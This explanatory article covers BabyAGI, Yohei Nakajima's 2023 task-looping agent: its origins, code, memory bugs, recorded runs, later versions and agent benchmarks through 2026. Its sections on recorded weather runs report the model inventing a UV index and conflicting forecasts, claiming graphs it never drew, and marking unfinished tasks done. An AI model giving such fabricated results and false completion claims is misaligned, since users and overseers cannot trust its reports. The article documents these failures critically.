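# BabyAGI (2023): Yohei Nakajima's task-driven autonomous agent

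## What did Yohei Nakajima build, and why?

BabyAGI is a short Python program that runs a large language model in a loop. The user types an objective in plain language, such as starting a company. The model carries out a task, generates further tasks from the result and puts the remaining ones in order. The program then moves on to the next task without waiting for a person. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published it in early April 2023 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It became one of the best-known early examples of an "autonomous agent" built on a language model.

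Many accounts use the name BabyAGI for more than one thing, which causes some confusion about what it could do. Nakajima first built a fuller prototype and showed it on Twitter in late March 2023. A write-up dated 28 March describes that prototype. The script that people downloaded from GitHub in April is a stripped-down version of about 140 lines.

### The building blocks

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one in a chat window, but programmers can also use one through an API (application programming interface). A program sends text over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which return the model's reply, and OpenAI charges for each call. The model retains nothing between calls, so each new request must include any information the model needs about earlier work.

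Someone who wants a language model to produce a business plan for capturing a fifth of the nail-polish market has to steer it with prompt after prompt. An agent automates this steering. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* describes an agent as ordinary software that sits in front of the model and sends it one question after another, each based on the last result, until the model has produced a full answer.

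Nakajima used embeddings for BabyAGI's memory. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For example, "research competitors" should be near "look up rival firms" and far from "write a poem". A vector store is a database that keeps these lists and finds the stored texts nearest to a new one. Kahn (2023) explains in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Pinecone, the vector store in BabyAGI, can serve as a kind of memory for GPT-4. The prototype also used LangChain, an open-source library for linking a series of model calls. LangChain had its own agents before BabyAGI existed.

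### An investor with a habit of automating things

Nakajima's career was in startups and venture capital. In Every's *This VC Is Slowly Automating His Job* (2023), an interview from two months before BabyAGI, he recounts trying to start a company straight out of college and making "every mistake possible". He went on to work for Techstars, where he found startups for about 30 accelerator programs, and for the venture firm Scrum Ventures. He then founded Untapped Capital, a $10 million fund for very young companies that he runs with Jessica Jackley. He learned some programming in high school, but he "has never held a job as a developer", according to a later version of BabyAGI's documentation reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

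Nakajima disliked doing anything twice. By February 2023 he had one bot that answered founders' questions by email and copied him in, another that summarized his correspondence before meetings, and another that drafted an investment memo from a startup's website. His fund's investors had started saying "We should Yohei this" about dull jobs. In an October 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled finding OpenAI's API in August 2022 and then building one or two small experiments a week. At first he used no-code tools. Later he realized that ChatGPT could write code for him, and one of the projects from that period, roughly his 70th by his count, became BabyAGI.

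### From HustleGPT to an "AI founder"

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer, told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and a single goal, to make as much money as possible, quickly and legally. Fall offered to act for it in the physical world and promised, "I will do everything you say". On GPT-4's instructions he set up a marketing site for eco-friendly products, buying a domain name for less than $10. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* that other people were running their own "HustleGPT challenge" within days. Over the same period, Fall's Twitter following grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000.

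Nakajima wanted to take part and had no time. Watching the others, he noticed that the human partners mostly did what the model told them to do. "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" was the question he put to himself, he told The Cognitive Revolution, and he gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous startup founder. Only two weekends lie between Fall's prompt and the write-up, so he must have worked on one of them. (In the same interview he placed the project before GPT-4, adding "I think". That can't be right if HustleGPT inspired it, since Fall was using GPT-4 from the start.)

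Nakajima modeled the design on his own working day. He starts at the top of his to-do list each morning, adds tasks as he finishes others or as emails come in, and occasionally reorders what is left. The prototype did the same with three prompts in an endless loop. The execution agent had the model answer the current task, the task creation agent had it propose new tasks based on the result, and the prioritization agent had it reorder the list. Each "agent" was only a call to a language model with different instructions.

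In another interview, Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, Nakajima said he added the last of these calls to remove duplicate tasks the program was producing. Since the call had to go through the list anyway, he had it reorder the tasks too. He came to regard the reordering as the new part of the design. The agents he knew of needed a person to set out the steps and their order beforehand, whereas BabyAGI's model could change its plan as it went.

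When Nakajima gave the prototype the objective of building a mobile health company, it worked through a business model, a fundraising strategy, a hiring plan and research on competitors. It produced only text and carried out none of these plans. He posted a video of it, and people asked whether it could do more than act as a startup founder. He tried "make the world a better place", got a list of ways to do so, and concluded that the loop would accept any objective. He therefore noticed its generality only after building it. He then tried paperclips, an example used in debates about AI risk. Kahn, who got the story from Nakajima by email, gives the same order of events.

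Fast Company Middle East reports instead that Nakajima set out to automate his own work as an investor, such as researching companies and new technologies. The HustleGPT account of his motive is probably more reliable, because he gave it in his own words in two interviews as well as to Kahn. The two accounts are similar, though. The article quotes the same morning to-do list routine that the design came from, and it may have mistaken the source of the method for the purpose of the project.

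### What the write-up is, and who wrote it

After the demo became popular, Nakajima felt that he "needed a research paper", he told Arize AI. The result was *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. It has an abstract, numbered sections and an academic "we", and a note at the top discloses that GPT-4 wrote it from the code base. GPT-4 also generated the flow charts from the code. Nakajima was by then in the habit of having ChatGPT write his code, so he may have written very little of either the program or the article himself.

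The stated aim of Nakajima's article is to demonstrate that language models have the potential to perform tasks autonomously within various constraints and contexts, but it gives no example of a run, success rate, costs or comparison with GPT-4 used on its own. In March 2023, the evidence that the loop could do something came from Nakajima's videos, and the article added a description of its parts.

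It does have four proposals for improving the agent:

- A security and safety agent would check what goes into the system and what comes out of it against ethical and safety guidelines.
- Task sequencing would record which tasks must be finished before another can start, so that tasks with no bearing on each other could run in parallel.
- Interim milestones on the way to the objective would let the system monitor its progress and change its strategy.
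- Live priority updates would bring in news from outside during a run, for instance by checking an email address for new priorities.

It is hard to establish how much of this represents Nakajima's own thinking. The account of the components is probably the most reliable part, since GPT-4 was working from the code, but even there a detail or two is uncertain. According to the write-up, task descriptions, constraints and results all go into Pinecone, but seven months later Nakajima could vouch only for the task names. The code would not have contained the proposals for future improvements, so either GPT-4 drew them from its general knowledge of AI systems or Nakajima put them in his prompt. The same is true of the article's long passage on risks. Nakajima endorsed the text in some loose sense by publishing it, but one can infer little more than that.

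His interviews are better evidence, and they match the article only in places. Checking email for new priorities sounds like him, since he does this with his own to-do list, and he later built a version of BabyAGI that could run several tasks at once. His emphasis on safety was different. The article proposes adding another AI component, while Nakajima advised Arize AI's audience to keep a human in the loop during testing, and to remove that person only once they had some confidence in the system and had set up monitors to catch errors.

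### The script and its name

People who had seen the prototype asked for the code. Nakajima wanted to introduce a framework that others could build on, so he cut the program down before releasing it. The prototype's execution agent had used LangChain and Zapier, a service that connects web applications, to search the web and add to files. He probably added these tools after the first weekend, since he told The Cognitive Revolution that the startup-founder runs were "all language because it was just OpenAI". The released script uses neither tool. It has 105 lines of code, including prompts but not comments or blank lines, and the only outside services it calls are OpenAI's and Pinecone's.

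Much of the confusion about BabyAGI's abilities comes from this cut. Kahn introduces it as software that can "take actions across the internet", but later explains that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, while versions by other developers, including LangChain's team, did. The script available in the first week of April described actions in text without carrying them out.

The name BabyAGI predates the script. When Nakajima shared the AI founder on Twitter, a friend called Jenny asked whether he had just built a baby AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that can match people across more or less any intellectual task. When he needed a name for the GitHub release, he found "task-driven autonomous agent" a mouthful and used the first nickname anyone had given the program. In the notes he published with the code, he explained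 the name's origin and added that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI.

### Was it the first?

The dates suggest that BabyAGI was not the first of its kind, though writers have often said it was. Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* (2024) calls it "the first open-source autonomous AI agent", and Alchemist Accelerator's *Influencer Series* (2025) repeats the claim with "framework" added.

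According to Ecosyste.ms, Nakajima created the GitHub repository for the script at 00:40 UTC on 3 April 2023, which was still Sunday afternoon in Seattle. In later documentation he refers to "the original BabyAGI from March 2023", but that date fits only the prototype, whose code he had not yet released. By the time he created the repository, Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, had already released a rival agent, Auto-GPT, on 30 March, according to Kahn. Auto-GPT was more elaborate and also ran on GPT-4.

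Auto-GPT may well be older than that. Ecosyste.ms lists its repository as created on 16 March, and Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* begins the project's history on the same day. A creation date doesn't prove that outsiders could see the code, but Nakajima remembered Auto-GPT slowly gathering about 40 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, before his write-up appeared and interest in Auto-GPT rose sharply. If he remembered correctly, Auto-GPT was public before 28 March, and so before both the write-up and the script.

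Nakajima and Auto-GPT's creator, Richards, seem to have arrived at similar programs independently within the same few weeks, just after GPT-4 became available. Kahn treats BabyAGI as one popular version of a category that Auto-GPT began, but Nakajima had shown his prototype before the date Kahn gives for Auto-GPT's upload. The two men also started with different aims. Richards had originally wanted an agent that would email him the day's AI news.

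Nakajima claims less credit than others give him. He told The Cognitive Revolution that BabyAGI "wasn't technically the first, but it was the first popular one". He told Arize AI that agents weren't new and that LangChain had already been using them. He thought this one had caught people's interest because it never stopped.

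## How does the loop work, step by step?

The released script runs a single loop with no built-in end. The user supplies an objective and a first task, which in several copies of the program are "Solve world hunger" and "Develop a task list". The first task goes onto an empty task list, and the program then repeats this cycle until someone interrupts it:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
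    context = names of the 5 stored tasks whose results
              lie closest to the objective
    result  = MODEL(objective, context, task)        # execution agent
    store the embedding of result, with the task's name and the result
    new     = MODEL(objective, task, result, tasks)  # task creation agent
    add new to the end of tasks
    tasks   = MODEL(objective, tasks)                # prioritization agent
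```

Each line containing MODEL calls the same language model. The three prompts are in short functions in one file, and ordinary Python code passes the text from one to the next.

Most of the detail here comes from two copies of the early code. A Chinese-language walkthrough, *通过prompt和context约束GPT4*, quotes most of the file as it stood shortly before 7 April 2023, when it had grown to about 200 lines. For *babyagi_scala*, the programmer waynejo translated what seems to be a slightly earlier version into the programming language Scala, keeping even Nakajima's comments and a grammatical mistake in one of the prompts.

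### The three prompts

The execution prompt describes the model as "an AI who performs one task based on the following objective", followed by the objective, the names of up to five earlier tasks, and the current task. The program treats whatever text the model returns as the result. It doesn't check that the text answers the task, so even a refusal or half a sentence counts.

The task creation prompt contains the objective, the task just completed, its result and the names of the tasks still waiting. It tells the model to create new tasks that "do not overlap with incomplete tasks" and to return them "as an array" (a list). But the code splits the reply at every line break and makes each line a task. It would therefore add an array written on one line as a single long task, and a blank line as a task with no name.

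The program uses a prioritization prompt, containing the objective and the names of all the waiting tasks, to have the model reorder the tasks, clean up their formatting, and return them as a numbered list. The prompt probably includes the cleanup instruction because the previous step can leave stray brackets and blank entries. The program splits the reply into lines, then splits each line at its first period into the task's number and name. These tasks replace the old list.

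The early prompt doesn't specify which end of the list should hold the most important task, although the program always takes the first. By May, the prompt required the model to sort tasks from highest to lowest priority and rank a task higher if others depended on it, as described in the Korean blog post *[오픈 소스 공부] babyagi 에 대해 알아보자* (hskimim, 2023).

### Settings and calls

Nakajima's write-up describes a GPT-4 system, but around the time of the release he ran the program on an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. He named that model for all three agents in a post of 3 April 2023, which Everyday AI's *Autonomous Agents Arrive* reproduces. Waynejo's port also uses text-davinci-003. The code from just before 7 April lets users choose the model in a settings file.

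Both copies use the same temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, so the text is more varied. The copies differ in one of their reply-length limits, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words; 100 tokens is about 75 English words).

| Call | Temperature | Reply limit in waynejo's port | Reply limit just before 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution agent | 0.7 | 2,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
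| Task creation agent | 0.5 | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Prioritization agent | 0.5 | 1,000 tokens | 100 tokens |

The drop from 1,000 to 100 tokens looks like an accident. In the later copy, all three agents call the model through one shared function with a default limit of 100, and only the execution agent sets its own limit. The change greatly affected the task list, as a user's log below shows.

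Each cycle takes three calls to the language model, two to the embedding model, and a search and a write in Pinecone. The embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, produces embeddings that are 1,536 numbers long. One of its two calls is unnecessary after the first cycle, because it recomputes the embedding of the objective, which stays fixed during a run.

### What the memory returns

After each task the program stores the embedding of the result in Pinecone, along with the task's name and the full text of the result. Before the next task it searches the store for the five entries closest to the objective. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which LangChain's *BabyAGI Notebook Example*, a port of the script to the LangChain library, sets explicitly. For the objective's embedding *q* and a stored result's embedding *r*, it is

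similarity(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (|*q*| |*r*|)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Searching by the objective is an odd choice, because the current task doesn't affect the search. Since the query *q* never changes, a stored result keeps the same score for the whole run. A new result gets into the top five only by scoring higher than one already there, however useful it is to the current task.

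In a Japanese user's log, published in *BabyAGIを触って、ソースを読んでみる*, the objective was to solve world hunger. For the first two tasks, the fifth of the five search results was an earlier task about successful sustainable agriculture projects. Newer entries then ranked above it and pushed it out of the results. Two cycles later, when the program reached a task on models of sustainable agriculture, the prompt no longer included the one earlier task on that subject.

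The search also returns only the names of tasks. According to the README (the explanatory page published with the code) in a copy of the *babyagi* repository, Pinecone is used to "store and retrieve task results for context", but the retrieval function discards the results and passes on the names. The model receives the full text of a result only once, in the task creation prompt immediately after the task is executed. If the third task compares ten suppliers and the ninth is to choose one of them, the execution agent will get at most the name of the third task, without the comparison itself.

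Because the prompt lists completed tasks by name only, the model may assume what their results were. In the Japanese log, the retrieved names included plans to research food banks, food cooperatives and community gardens. The model began its next answer by stating that, based on these completed tasks, "it is clear" that all three can help, although the prompt contained no findings to support that.

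Users noticed that the results went unused. Ecosyste.ms' *yoheinakajima/babyagi issues and pull requests* includes the questions "Is result needed in Pinecone metadata?" and "Why store result in a vectorstore?" In *agents task indexes*, a discussion on the forum of the software project LlamaIndex, one developer observed that the original saves each result and "never uses it", and guessed that the search was meant to avoid repeating work. The Chinese walkthrough gives the same explanation. Hskimim thinks the fixed query is meant to keep the program consistent with the user's original request.

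If the names of completed tasks were meant to prevent repetition, they go to the wrong agent. The task creation agent decides what to do next, but its prompt lists only the tasks still waiting and the one just finished, so it can easily propose a task that the program carried out five cycles ago. Users filed reports with titles such as "Some tasks are repeated many times". The missing history is a likely cause, though the titles alone can't confirm it.

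### Did the first release use its memory at all?

Nakajima's first version may have left the search results out of the execution agent's prompt. In waynejo's port, the agent runs the search and receives the names of five completed tasks, but builds its prompt from only the objective and the current task. Because the port follows the Python closely, the likeliest explanation is that the first version had the same gap and that Nakajima or a contributor filled it within days. The code from just before 7 April puts the names into the prompt, after the words "Take into account these previously completed tasks". LangChain's notebook does the same.

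This is an inference from a translation, and waynejo may have dropped the phrase by mistake. The port differs from the Python code in other ways, such as stopping when the task list is empty.

The README gives the inference a little support. It describes the execution prompt as consisting of a description of the AI's job, the objective and the task, and doesn't mention earlier tasks. But it kept this wording after an update dated 5 April, around the time when the code did include earlier tasks, so it may have been out of date or incomplete. Another translation, Outlines' *babyagi.py*, has no earlier tasks in its prompt either, but it can't help settle the question because it leaves out the vector store, according to a note at the top of the file.

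### Instructions the code does not enforce

The prioritization prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", but the program doesn't compare the new list with the old one, so any task the model leaves out or merges into another is lost. The program also drops any line of the reply that has no period. It empties the old list before reading the reply, so a blank reply deletes every waiting task. A later version, quoted in *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, keeps the old list when the reply is empty and prints a warning.

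A less obvious problem is that the program can overwrite earlier results when task numbers repeat. It gives each new task a number but sends the prioritization agent only the task names, then adopts whatever numbers the model writes. It uses those numbers to label stored results, so the result of task 4 becomes "result_4" and replaces any existing entry with that label.

To prevent collisions, the prompt instructs the model to start numbering the list one above the task just completed, so task 8 should follow task 7. If the model started the list at 1 instead, the program would overwrite the first result, then prompt the model for a list starting at 2 and overwrite the second. It could continue this way through its whole memory.

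A later edit made this happen in every cycle. In the May version that hskimim quotes, the model must number the list from 1 each time, so the top task is always number 1 and each result replaces the previous one in the vector store. According to the title of one report in Ecosyste.ms, the label is always "result_1", "hence a single embedding vector is stored (and constantly replaced)".

At first, LangChain's port also took its labels from the model's numbers. *Fix issue 7445 (#7635)* added the program's own count of cycles to each label after users ran into errors saving results.

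### A recorded run: interstellar travel

LangChain's notebook for its port of BabyAGI includes the output of a complete short run. The objective was "Interstellar Travel" and the first task was "brush my teeth". The run stopped after three cycles because LangChain's developers had added an optional limit. They describe BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and the output fits that description.

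In the first cycle the model returned a refusal, with the explanation that brushing teeth did not fit the objective and a request for a task related to interstellar travel. The program stored this reply as the result and continued without detecting a problem. The task creation agent's prompt contained the objective, so the loop still recovered from the irrelevant first task. After the reordering, the list held six sensible tasks, including the cost of a spacecraft, a navigation system and the risks of the journey.

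The model numbered these six tasks 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, but the last should have been 7. If the program had carried out that task as number 1, its result would have replaced the one for "brush my teeth". The next reordering happened to renumber the task before its turn came.

The second task was to investigate the cost of building a spacecraft. The model's answer was a plan to research materials and labor and look for savings, with no cost figure. The program still removed the task from the list, which now held eleven tasks, five left over and six new. The risk analysis had dropped from third to tenth.

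The third answer, on the navigation system, is the strangest. The model wrote that it would take into account "the previously completed tasks", and named five:

- improving the efficiency and cost of interstellar travel
- protecting travelers against extreme gravitational forces
- keeping them alive in extreme environments
- evaluating the environmental impact
- storing and managing resources for long journeys

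The run had completed only two tasks, one about brushing teeth and one about the cost of a spacecraft, and only the first item on the list is similar to either.

The five items were probably left in the store by earlier runs, although the notebook doesn't print what the search returned. The notebook creates a new Pinecone index only if none with the same name exists, so a second run would also search the first run's entries, and five is the number of names the search can return. The model could also have invented the items, but the Japanese log makes leftover entries more plausible. In that run the program did print the names, and five "previously completed" tasks appeared before it had completed any.

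The code from just before 7 April stored every objective's results together, so tasks from an old project could turn up in an unrelated new one. The version in the Japanese log separates the results by objective, but its user still got leftovers, presumably from an earlier run with the same objective.

### How fast the list grows

The lengths in the interstellar run, 1, 6 and 11, follow from simple arithmetic. Each cycle removes one task and adds some number *k* of new ones. If *L* tasks are waiting at the start of a cycle, the next cycle starts with

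*L* − 1 + *k*

provided that the reordering loses nothing. LangChain's run began with one task and gained six, which gives 1 − 1 + 6 = 6. It gained six again in the second cycle, and 6 − 1 + 6 = 11. At that rate 51 tasks would be waiting after ten cycles, with ten done.

The list grows when *k* is more than 1 and stays the same length when *k* is 1. The program can finish only if some cycles produce no new tasks, but the early prompt calls for "new tasks" every time and doesn't give the model the option to return none. Hskimim expected the number of new tasks to fall gradually, since they mustn't overlap with those already waiting, but thought this would take many cycles.

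The 100-token limit on the prioritization agent's reply also kept the list short, because the program lost any tasks that didn't fit. 100 tokens is about 75 words, enough for perhaps seven short tasks or four long ones. The lists in the Japanese log have 1, 5, 4 and 4 tasks, and the last two break off mid-sentence, as one would expect if that version still had the limit.

One of those broken tasks was to establish "a system for efficient and effective", with nothing after it. In the next cycle it had an ending about community-led food production projects, which the model had apparently added while reordering the list. The list before the cut had included a system for "efficient and effective food distribution", so a task about distributing food may have turned into one about growing it.

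The early script also keeps running when the task list is empty. It skips the execution step, sends the last result to the task creation agent again, and continues with whatever the agent returns. In the later version in *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, the model can reply that there are no tasks to add, and the program prints "Done." and exits when the list runs out.

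## What did the loop achieve when people ran it?

The released script had no tools, so it could only write about a task. If the task was to call ten suppliers, the model wrote a paragraph about calling suppliers and the program crossed the task off. Writing was enough for an objective like listing business ideas, but not for one like reporting the weather, which needs outside facts.

LangChain's developers chose a weather report for San Francisco as their example. Their documentation contains logs of four runs, two without tools and two with web search, all with the model's temperature at 0.

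### A weather report without tools

LangChain's JavaScript documentation shows one of the runs without tools. It lasted three cycles, the maximum the developers had set. The first task, "Make a todo list", produced a sensible five-step plan. The second was to check the current temperature, and the model answered that it would use "an online weather service", though it had no access to one. The program treated this answer as a result and moved on without the temperature.

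For the third task, the model gave the UV index as "moderate, with a value of 5" and added advice about sunscreen. It had no source for the number. This is a worse failure than the promise, which plainly contained no data, because the invented 5 looks like a measurement. The program had no way to distinguish either response from a real answer.

In the other run without tools, from LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, the model invented two forecasts that disagree. In the second cycle it claimed to have gathered data and forecast 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then in the third it forecast 60 to 70. The memory passed on only the names of earlier tasks, so the model didn't have the first range when it wrote the second.

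Neither run reached the task of writing the report. In the JavaScript run, that task was last of eleven after both the first and second cycles. Collecting data first was reasonable, but the program kept adding more data to collect. One update put the UV index, which had not been on the list a cycle earlier, at the top and dropped eight of the ten waiting tasks, including wind speed and weather alerts. With a higher cycle limit, the program might therefore have invented more readings and still not written the report.

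### The same report with web search

For the other two runs, LangChain replaced the execution agent's single model call with a small agent that could search the web. LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* explains that the earlier version "made stuff up". The small agent reasons, uses a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until the model gives a final answer.

Search gave the model real information. In the *BabyAGI with Tools* run, which dates in the search results place on 9 April 2023, the search returned a high of 67°F, a west-northwest wind of 10 to 15 mph and a clear to partly cloudy sky. In the second cycle, the model used these details to write two sentences that could serve as a short weather report, but it gave the day's high as the current temperature.

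The program did not check whether it had met the objective, so it kept running. The list grew to 18 tasks, seven of them beginning "Include any relevant data from", and the next task was to research the current weather again. The run ended only because LangChain had limited it to three cycles.

The JavaScript run with search went wrong in the same way, but sooner. The objective was a short report on the day's weather. When the program reached the task "Make a todo list", the model instead described the weather as sunny and 70 degrees, with light winds and low humidity. That was more or less the report the user wanted, but the program recorded it as the result of making a to-do list and spent nine more cycles on forecasts, averages and graphs. None of the task lists in the log includes writing the report.

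Some of the later results only look like data. When the task was to find the past week's average precipitation, the model returned "7-hour rain and snow with 24-hour rain accumulation". This was probably a website's description of its weather maps, since a later answer repeats the phrase and adds "radar and satellite maps".

Two tasks called for graphs, but the agent had no tool that could draw one. The program accepted the model's answers to both anyway. For the first, the model had repeated the task's description of the graph. For the second, it had written that the forecast "can be seen in the graph created".

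The fifth and tenth tasks were both to research the average wind speed over the past month, and the answers were 3.2 and 2.7 meters per second. The repeat seems to have started as a waiting task about the past *week*, which the model changed to the past month when it rewrote the list. The task creation and prioritization agents had no record of finished tasks that could have exposed the duplicate, and the execution agent never received the earlier figure. The log doesn't show where either number came from, so one of them may be correct.

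### How much the runs can show

LangChain published these logs to teach programmers how to use its library. They cover one objective, with no repeated trials and no comparison with the model working alone, so they can't establish a success rate. The objective was also a poor test of planning, since a single web search could achieve it.

In an April 2023 comparison of agent projects, LangChain said it expected BabyAGI's design to help with longer and more complex jobs. LangChain's ordinary agents chose one step at a time and sometimes forgot their original objective after a few steps. BabyAGI planned a sequence of tasks and updated it after each result. LangChain described its expectation as an intuition and supported it with anecdotes.

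Three cycles may also be too few to judge an agent. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a comparison of agent frameworks, found that TaskWeaver solved nothing in its first two iterations. Its success rate rose quickly between the third and tenth, then leveled off. A TaskWeaver iteration isn't equivalent to a BabyAGI cycle, so the result is only a reason for caution about the shorter runs.

In each of the search runs, the small agent found the day's weather while working on a single task, and the surrounding loop added nothing useful to that answer. For this objective, the user would have done better with the small agent alone.

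Reports from users were mixed. Kahn mentions videos of people using BabyAGI to run a sales-prospecting operation, but people are less likely to post videos of failures. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that general-purpose agents of the time had little capacity for specific tasks "beyond making lists". Some users got BabyAGI to simplify and test code, with a lot of handholding. The article also reproduces a post of 8 April 2023 about a coding agent that two brothers, inspired by Nakajima, had built. The user writes tests for a feature and the agent keeps working until the code passes them, which gives the loop both a check on its results and a point at which to stop.

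### Did anyone test it properly?

Researchers seem to have described BabyAGI more often than they measured it. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) suggests adding feedback so that the agents could learn from their own performance. *From Static to Dynamic* (2023) points out that BabyAGI can't recognize and update obsolete stored knowledge, which would matter for something like a weather forecast. Both criticisms concern the design and come without scores for how well the program worked.

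Auto-GPT's developers had a benchmark for comparing agents on categories such as code, retrieval, memory and safety. The AutoGPT (2024) repository contains a folder of BabyAGI reports from 11 September 2023, alongside folders for seven other agents, so someone ran BabyAGI through it. Socket's *agbenchmark*, a page about the benchmark's software, gives an earlier ranking from July 2023. It lists only the top three agents (Beebot, mini-agi and Auto-GPT, in that order), so BabyAGI may have placed lower or not yet taken part.

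No controlled test of BabyAGI seems to have been published. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) shows what such a test could look like. In one of its two test environments, a simulated shop with 1,181,436 products from Amazon, an agent had to buy the product that matched an instruction. The researchers scored the outcomes and compared language models in an Auto-GPT-style setup with a baseline model trained to imitate examples of the task.

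### How Nakajima changed the design

Nakajima's later versions dealt with several of these faults. BabyBeeAGI put more of the work into one long task-management prompt. AI Agent Store's *Agentic AI Comparison* describes it as revising its task list, assigning a tool to each task and keeping a summary of the session. One of those tools was web search, according to the setup instructions for *BabyAGI UI*, a web interface for Nakajima's agents. The longer prompt also had drawbacks. E2B's directory of AI agents lists slower processing and occasional errors, which it attributes to GPT-4.

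BabyCatAGI, at about 300 lines, was a bigger change. E2B lists these differences from the original:

- The task creation agent runs once, at the start, so the list can't keep growing.
- Each task can depend on earlier ones, and the program retrieves their results for it.
- The search tool finds web pages, reads them in pieces and extracts the relevant information.
- The program combines the results into a summary report at the end.

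On the weather objective, this design would have retrieved the first wind-speed figure for any task that depended on it and finished with a report. But because it created the tasks only once, it could not revise the plan during a run, which was the ability Nakajima had regarded as new in BabyAGI. The listed changes also don't include a check on whether a result is true.

BabyAGI still had trouble stopping when it could create more work for itself. In July 2023 Nakajima let it use itself as a skill. It kept starting new copies, none of which completed the task, according to his post in Dataconomy's *Baby AGI vs AutoGPT* (2023).

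In October 2024 he released babyagi-2o, a 174-line program that replaced the three separate agents with a single model running in a loop. The model writes new tools when needed and can mark the task finished. In principle it could write a function to fetch the San Francisco forecast, run it, report the answer and stop. But the model still evaluates its own work, so it can mark a task finished when it isn't.

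### Agents in late 2026

Agents can now complete far longer jobs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour in March 2025. Later public models have reached several hours.

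The tests have also grown longer. The longest of LangChain's weather runs had ten cycles, while tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026) take an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time.

Better models and better loops could both have contributed to this progress. Their effects can be separated by testing different loops with the same model, as *SUPER* (2024) did with GPT-4o on setting up and running code from research projects. A basic agent that alternated between reasoning and acting solved 37.0% of the subproblems. Adding a better way to edit files raised this to 41.6%, and a different design, SWE-agent, reached 46.1%, about nine percentage points above the basic agent.

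The reverse experiment keeps the loop fixed and changes the model. In August 2026 Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a web programming framework, tested models on 21 small programming tasks, with three runs of each. Every model worked in the same minimal agent, with a short prompt and one tool for running commands. Results that Ruby on Rails published four days later include two pairs of successive models:

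| Older model | Successful runs out of 63 | Newer model | Successful runs out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 42 | GLM 5.3 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Claude Opus 5 | 58 |

Each newer model succeeded in eight more runs than the one before, a gain of about 13 percentage points, with the same loop. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its runs, so a more elaborate loop could add little on this test. These results, together with the many model releases since 2023, suggest that better models account for most of the gain on short programming tasks. The evidence is weaker for jobs that last hours, where an agent must keep track of more earlier work and the design of the loop may matter more.

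Commercial products are harder to interpret because they differ in both respects. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tested four on everyday tasks. Manus scored 0.645, Genspark 0.635, ChatGPT-Agent 0.626 and Minimax-Agent 0.562. The first two come from companies that build on other firms' models, so a company can evidently compete with OpenAI's agent without training the underlying model. The scores don't show how much the loop contributed.

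A more direct test would be to run Nakajima's 2023 script with a 2026 model, but nobody seems to have published such a test. A current model would probably report that it had no weather data instead of inventing a UV index, and it should be better at keeping a task list intact. It still couldn't look up the temperature, access its earlier results or end the run, because the early script provides no way to do any of these.

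Some newer agents also lack a reliable way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) used an automated tool to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever, then checked the results by hand. It confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, under 1% of those searched, though the tool may have missed others. Most came from unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one project, the program keeps requesting a plan from the model until it gets one that works.

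## How did BabyAGI spread, and what risks did its release raise?

Nakajima had never run an open-source project and was surprised, Kahn reports, when other developers started downloading and running his code. Within days they were also changing it.

### A small core for others to build on

A key design goal in the April 2023 README was to keep BabyAGI simple enough for people to understand and build on. Contributors were to make small changes, avoid extensive rewrites and explain the use case for any new feature.

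Proposals came in faster than Nakajima could review them. In a note of 5 April, he said he would look at code at night, after his children were in bed. He was "torn on keeping it simple vs expanding", but leaned towards a simple core, with the repository as a central place to compare and discuss the extensions people were building. He named a combination with LangChain as one possible direction.

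BabyAGI's vision document, which the project circulated for comment, describes an AI-powered "task management system" as the center of every future assistant. The system would need memory and tools to create, order and carry out tasks. Web browsing would be the only tool in the core, and developers could add others. The project would also collect "recipes", guides with code for particular uses, instead of building a solution for each use into the program.

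### Ports, forks and added tools

Other developers soon added tools the script lacked. LangChain's port could search the web by 9 April, six days after Nakajima created the repository.

Some developers started from a fork of BabyAGI, which is a copy of its repository in another user's account. GitHub records where a fork came from, so the origins of these projects are well documented. *Agent-LLM* began as one of these forks. Its owner archived the fork on 18 April 2023 and moved the project to its own repository.

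Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists another fork, created on 16 April, which added persistent memory and support for models that run on the user's computer. The fork took its internet search from BabyCatAGI, a later version by Nakajima, so people were also adding code from his newer programs to their copies of the original.

CAMEL, a research project on conversations between AI agents, included a version of BabyAGI's loop. A ChatGPT plugin split the loop into separate requests to set the objective, add a task and carry out the next task. The plugin needs a new request for each task, whereas the original BabyAGI moves on to the next by itself.

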